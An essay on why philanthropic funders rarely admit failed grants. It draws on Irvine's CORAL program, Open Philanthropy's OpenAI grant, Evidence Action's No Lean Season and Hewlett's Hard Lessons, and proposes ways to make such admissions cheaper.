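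In AI safety, a funder may not know whether a bet failed. A vaccination program can count the children it vaccinates, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a research agenda reduces the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy's reviewers disagreed about the quality of one of MIRI's papers. If a funder publicly calls such work a failure, the grantee can reasonably dispute that opinion, so the funder may prefer to say nothing.

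### Why staff keep a failing project going

Before a funder can admit a failure publicly, its staff have to admit it to each other. Economists have modeled why people continue with failing projects instead. In 1989 Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut described a manager who learns privately that a project is going badly. Dropping it would reveal that the manager chose it on poor information, so he or she may continue even when stopping would be more profitable. In 1996 Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole added that people who want to look like fast learners overreact to new information early in their careers, but later become too reluctant to change course because doing so suggests that their earlier judgment was wrong. Both models are about business managers, but if they apply to funders, a program officer who chose a grantee years ago would be slower to drop it than a newcomer.

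The James Irvine Foundation in California published an unusually detailed account of such a case. In 1999 its board approved CORAL, an eight-year program of after-school activities meant to improve the school performance of struggling students in five cities. The foundation eventually committed $58 million, the most it had ever spent on one initiative. Walker (2007), in *Midcourse Corrections to a Major Initiative*, reports that trouble appeared in the test city, Pasadena, before the other four had started. Several board members were worried, but the staff thought they could solve the problems with more planning time and technical help, and the board let them go ahead.

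By 2003 the foundation had spent more than $30 million. Too few students had enrolled, each cost more than twice what public funders would pay, and outside evaluators gave most of the programs low ratings. New research had also cast doubt on whether after-school programs could do much for school performance. Even so, Walker thinks the foundation might have carried on if a fall in the stock market hadn't cut its assets by 20 percent just as new leaders were arriving.

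One possible explanation for why funders find it hard to admit that a bet failed is the incentives at foundations. Staff who work on a single initiative depend on it for their jobs and come to sympathize with its grantees. Boards pay more attention to new grants than to old ones. People don't want to be told that they gave up on a hard problem, so continuing a failing program can feel safer than ending it. The foundation also has to give away the same amount of money whether its grantees do well or badly.

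The timing fits the economic models, because the new leaders had less to lose by criticizing their predecessors' choice. But James Canales, the new president, had helped launch CORAL as a vice president, and he accepted his share of the blame in the report's foreword. His promotion may have made it easier for him to admit the mistake.

Walker has a stake in this story because he ran Public/Private Ventures, the firm that Irvine hired to assess CORAL. The firm recommended concentrating on reading and writing, and then earned about $500,000 a year for helping to make the change. Four of the five cities completed it. When Irvine admitted the failure, it could therefore also report a rescue, which must have made the admission easier to publish.

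### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is one of its best-known AI bets and the hardest to grade. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, $30 million over three years, in March 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit less than two years old. The money was for general support, but Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week. He expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), more analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

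OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's staff thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and they wanted to influence an organization that was building the technology. They described the grant as hits-based, meaning that they were willing to pay a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

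Open Philanthropy's staff planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the leading AI groups, and whether the two organizations agreed about the main risks. They planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end. They would consider renewing the grant if OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing the risk, or if Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

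These criteria are better than those most funders publish, but they make failure hard to establish. Even a disastrous partnership could change the funder's thinking, and so meet part of the first test. OpenAI could pass the second by advancing AI as fast as possible, which would be bad if it did so recklessly. Only the renewal test concerns whether the risk went down, and Open Philanthropy didn't say what evidence would show whether it had.

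No record has turned up of Open Philanthropy renewing its partnership with OpenAI or saying publicly whether it worked. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board, including Helen Toner, who once worked at Open Philanthropy.

Someone could argue that the grant to OpenAI succeeded. Open Philanthropy's forecast was right, since OpenAI became one of the most important AI companies in the world, and Open Philanthropy got a board seat for $10 million a year while the company was still small. OpenAI had other large sources of income, so it would probably have grown without the grant. A director who pressed for safety research in those years may have influenced people who later shaped the field. And if the chance of a large effect was always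 small, a disappointing result doesn't mean the bet was bad.

The same facts can also be used to argue that the grant failed. If OpenAI didn't need the money, then Open Philanthropy was mostly buying influence, and the events of 2023 suggest that even a majority of the board couldn't control the company. The grant may also have made OpenAI more respectable among people who worried about AI, and so helped it recruit them. A critic who believes OpenAI sped up a dangerous race would count that as harm. Karnofsky's example of a bet with a 90 percent chance of accomplishing nothing leaves out the possibility that a grant makes things worse.

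The two sides mostly disagree about what OpenAI would have done without the partnership. The best evidence would be what Karnofsky said in board meetings and what changed afterwards, but directors generally have to keep that confidential. The events of 2023 are weaker evidence than they seem, because Karnofsky had left the board by then and the company was far larger. Although the forecast was good, the benefit of the board seat remains unproven.

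Personal ties would complicate any verdict on the OpenAI partnership. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page containing this disclosure before publication. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, a competitor. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to an editor's note on Karnofsky (2016), *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. He joined Anthropic in 2025, according to a copy of his Wikipedia entry, *Holden Karnofsky*, so the person who knows most about the partnership would now be judging a competitor of his employer.

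### Funders that published their failures

GiveWell and Evidence Action, a charity that tests and expands anti-poverty programs, handled one failure about as openly as anyone has. Evidence Action's No Lean Season program lent poor farm workers in Bangladesh about $20 for a bus ticket to a city, where they could find work in the hungry months before harvest. Trials in 2008 and 2014 found that the offer led more people to migrate and raised their families' incomes. A 2013 trial failed, possibly because of political violence that year. GiveWell named the program a top charity in late 2017.

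That season Evidence Action offered loans to about 158,000 households, nearly ten times as many as the year before, and ran another trial. The offer had no detectable effect on migration. Staff may have lent mostly to people who would have migrated anyway, but nobody was sure. GiveWell wrote in *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* that it now expected half as much extra migration as before, which also halved its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness. GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed to take the program off GiveWell's list of top charities.

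The admission seems to have improved Evidence Action's standing with its main supporter, GiveWell. *A Charity That's Not Afraid To Fail* (Aizenman 2019), a report on American public radio, quotes a GiveWell employee as saying, "It makes us trust them more." She added that people who used GiveWell's research had responded well. GiveWell had recommended the program and benefited from presenting its failure as a sign of integrity. But it also kept funding Evidence Action's other work, which is better evidence of trust than the employee's praise.

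A second round of bad news did more damage. In early 2019 Evidence Action learned of allegations that someone had forged the program's government approval and that an official had asked for a bribe. Its partner in Bangladesh refused to cooperate with investigators. Separately, an accident at a brick kiln killed five migrants, four of them teenagers, whose households had received loans. Another funder, the Global Innovation Fund, suspended its payments immediately after hearing of the deaths and the alleged misconduct, according to the fund's *No Lean Season*. Evidence Action ended the program that year.

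GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* set out most of this in public, including a $400 payment that broke Evidence Action's rules, though GiveWell withheld the partner's name on legal advice. GiveWell concluded that its good opinion of Evidence Action had barely changed. It planned to move the leftover money to Evidence Action's deworming program and to advise Good Ventures to cut its next grant to that program by the same amount, so the leftover money would not increase the program's total funding.

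Good Ventures had given almost $3 million to develop No Lean Season and had also provided much of the leftover money. So the donors behind Open Philanthropy could accept a public failure, at least when a trial had measured it and the charity agreed. Evidence Action could agree because it had other programs to run, whereas an AI safety group with one research agenda would be agreeing to its own closure.

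GiveWell has also published failures that were more clearly its own. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) compares two past grants with GiveWell's original forecasts. GiveWell estimated that $17 million for vaccination incentives in Nigeria had averted 7,900 deaths, against a forecast of 4,300. It estimated that a grant for vitamin A supplements had averted only about 450, against a forecast of 2,200. GiveWell had overestimated how many children were deficient and underestimated how many would get the supplements anyway. It still ranks the supplement program among the best it has found.

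The vitamin A review also criticized two exits. Helen Keller Intl, which ran the program, had left two Nigerian states soon after starting there because GiveWell's new estimates for them fell below its funding threshold. There was no plan for local governments to take over, which may have contributed to a later fall in the share of children reached. GiveWell now intends to ask about exit plans earlier, a lesson funders are unlikely to learn if they never review their past grants.

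GiveWell published its first formal reviews of individual grants about 18 years after Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it. Twelve days later, it found an error that had roughly halved its estimate of the deaths averted by all its funding for the vaccination program, so it corrected the page and explained the mistake. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell's staff conceded that it hadn't always done such reviews as well as it should have. If the field's most open funder took that long to publish formal reviews, the obstacle for funders is partly the work involved.

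In 2007, the same year as Irvine, the Hewlett Foundation published *Hard Lessons*, a report on its own failure. Hewlett had spent more than $20 million over ten years trying to reduce poverty in three neighborhoods near San Francisco, and in a statement about the report it described the effort as largely unsuccessful. The researchers it had hired found that the participants gave very different but equally plausible accounts of what went wrong. Hewlett had never explained how its half dozen goals would together produce lasting change.

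In *Let's Stop Reinventing Potholes* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007), Paul Brest and James Canales, the presidents of Hewlett and Irvine, then defended their decision to publish. They admitted that foundations face little pressure to be honest, since the public knows little about them and grantees rarely criticize them. They also wrote that the West Oakland part of Hewlett's effort had "imploded", and partly blamed mistrust of outsiders and factions among community leaders. Hewlett got credit for its humility for an admission that also publicly faulted West Oakland's leaders for failing to work together.

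Hewlett's reputation seems to have gained. Joel Fleishman, a Duke University professor whom Hewlett quoted, thought that such candor would make foundations' claims of success more believable. Four years later, Cohen wrote in *Foundations Embrace Failure* (2011) that the report was widely seen as candidly self-critical. Press coverage of Irvine was more mixed. Youth Today's *Is Reading Fundamental After School* (2008) repeated Walker's judgment that the first $30 million had produced little, alongside an account of a former president's $717,000 pay package. Irvine's report gave a reporter a reason to bring up the pay story again.

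Neither foundation appears to have lost anything serious by admitting failure, but each lived on its own endowment and had no outside donors who could leave. GiveWell depends on donors, but they come to it for published research and would notice if it hid bad results. Coefficient Giving is in a different position because most of its money comes from one couple and it can advise its client donors in private. The good experiences of GiveWell and the two foundations are encouraging, but funders that expected an admission to hurt them probably never made one.

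### Making admissions cheaper

A funder can make a failure easier to admit by deciding in advance what would count as one. Staff who stop because a condition wasn't met don't have to claim new insight into the grantee, and the grantee has had time to prepare. Evidence Action had committed to closing programs that stopped working, so it had little to explain when No Lean Season's trial failed. Open Philanthropy set conditions for CFAR and questions for OpenAI, but it never reported publicly how either grantee did on the last ones.

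Fixed deadlines work poorly for hits-based giving, because a project may show nothing for years before it succeeds. If half of a funder's eventual hits still look like failures after three years, a strict three-year rule would end support for that half. MacArthur's nuclear grantees complained that their deadline was too short. It makes more sense to write down the assumption behind the grant and stop funding if it turns out to be false. CORAL assumed that after-school programs could raise school performance, and new research undercut that assumption before the final results were in. For the OpenAI grant, the funder could have said that the partnership should change at least two important decisions within two years, as judged by someone other than Karnofsky.

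A funder can also grade all its bets but publish only the totals, so that no individual grantee is publicly marked as a failure. One forum reader suggested that Open Philanthropy sort its hits-based grants into four loose groups, from misses to home runs. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* had already proposed a study in 2016 and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. The totals could distinguish good funders from weak ones fairly reliably. Across 100 bets, a funder with a 10 percent success rate would have at least six hits 94 percent of the time, while one with a 3 percent success rate would have that many only 8 percent of the time.

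That holds only if the grading is accurate. If graders mistook one failure in 20 for a hit, the weaker funder would report about eight hits on average instead of three, and would look nearly as good as a better funder whose grants were graded accurately. Staff grading their own grants could easily be that generous. The closest Open Philanthropy has come to publishing such totals is its January 2023 tally of past grants, which addressed what to fund next rather than which grants had failed.

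Outside reviewers would help, and Walker recommends scheduling an external review halfway through any large initiative, before anyone knows whether it is in trouble. Irvine ordered its review only after problems appeared, and Brest and Canales said this had harmed its relationship with grantees. Walker's firm won the contract to fix the problems it found, which a reviewer shouldn't be able to do. Reviewers who understand the research but don't depend on the funder are harder to find in AI safety. The outside reviewers Open Philanthropy used for MIRI are a reasonable model, despite MIRI's objections.

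Delaying publication is probably the simplest way to protect a grantee. If the funder waits two years, the grantee can look for new donors and its staff can find other jobs before the criticism appears. The delay can hurt other funders, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI, since they may back the same failing idea in the meantime. The funder may also lose interest in publishing. GiveWell decided not to publish its old charity reviews because they were out of date.

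The funder should therefore write the account when the grant ends, while people still remember what happened. It should show the account to the grantee and agree with them on a publication date that neither side can postpone. It could publish the totals for all its bets every year without this delay. For a grant the size of OpenAI's, a delay wouldn't hide who the grantee was, but it would let the people involved write after they had left the board.
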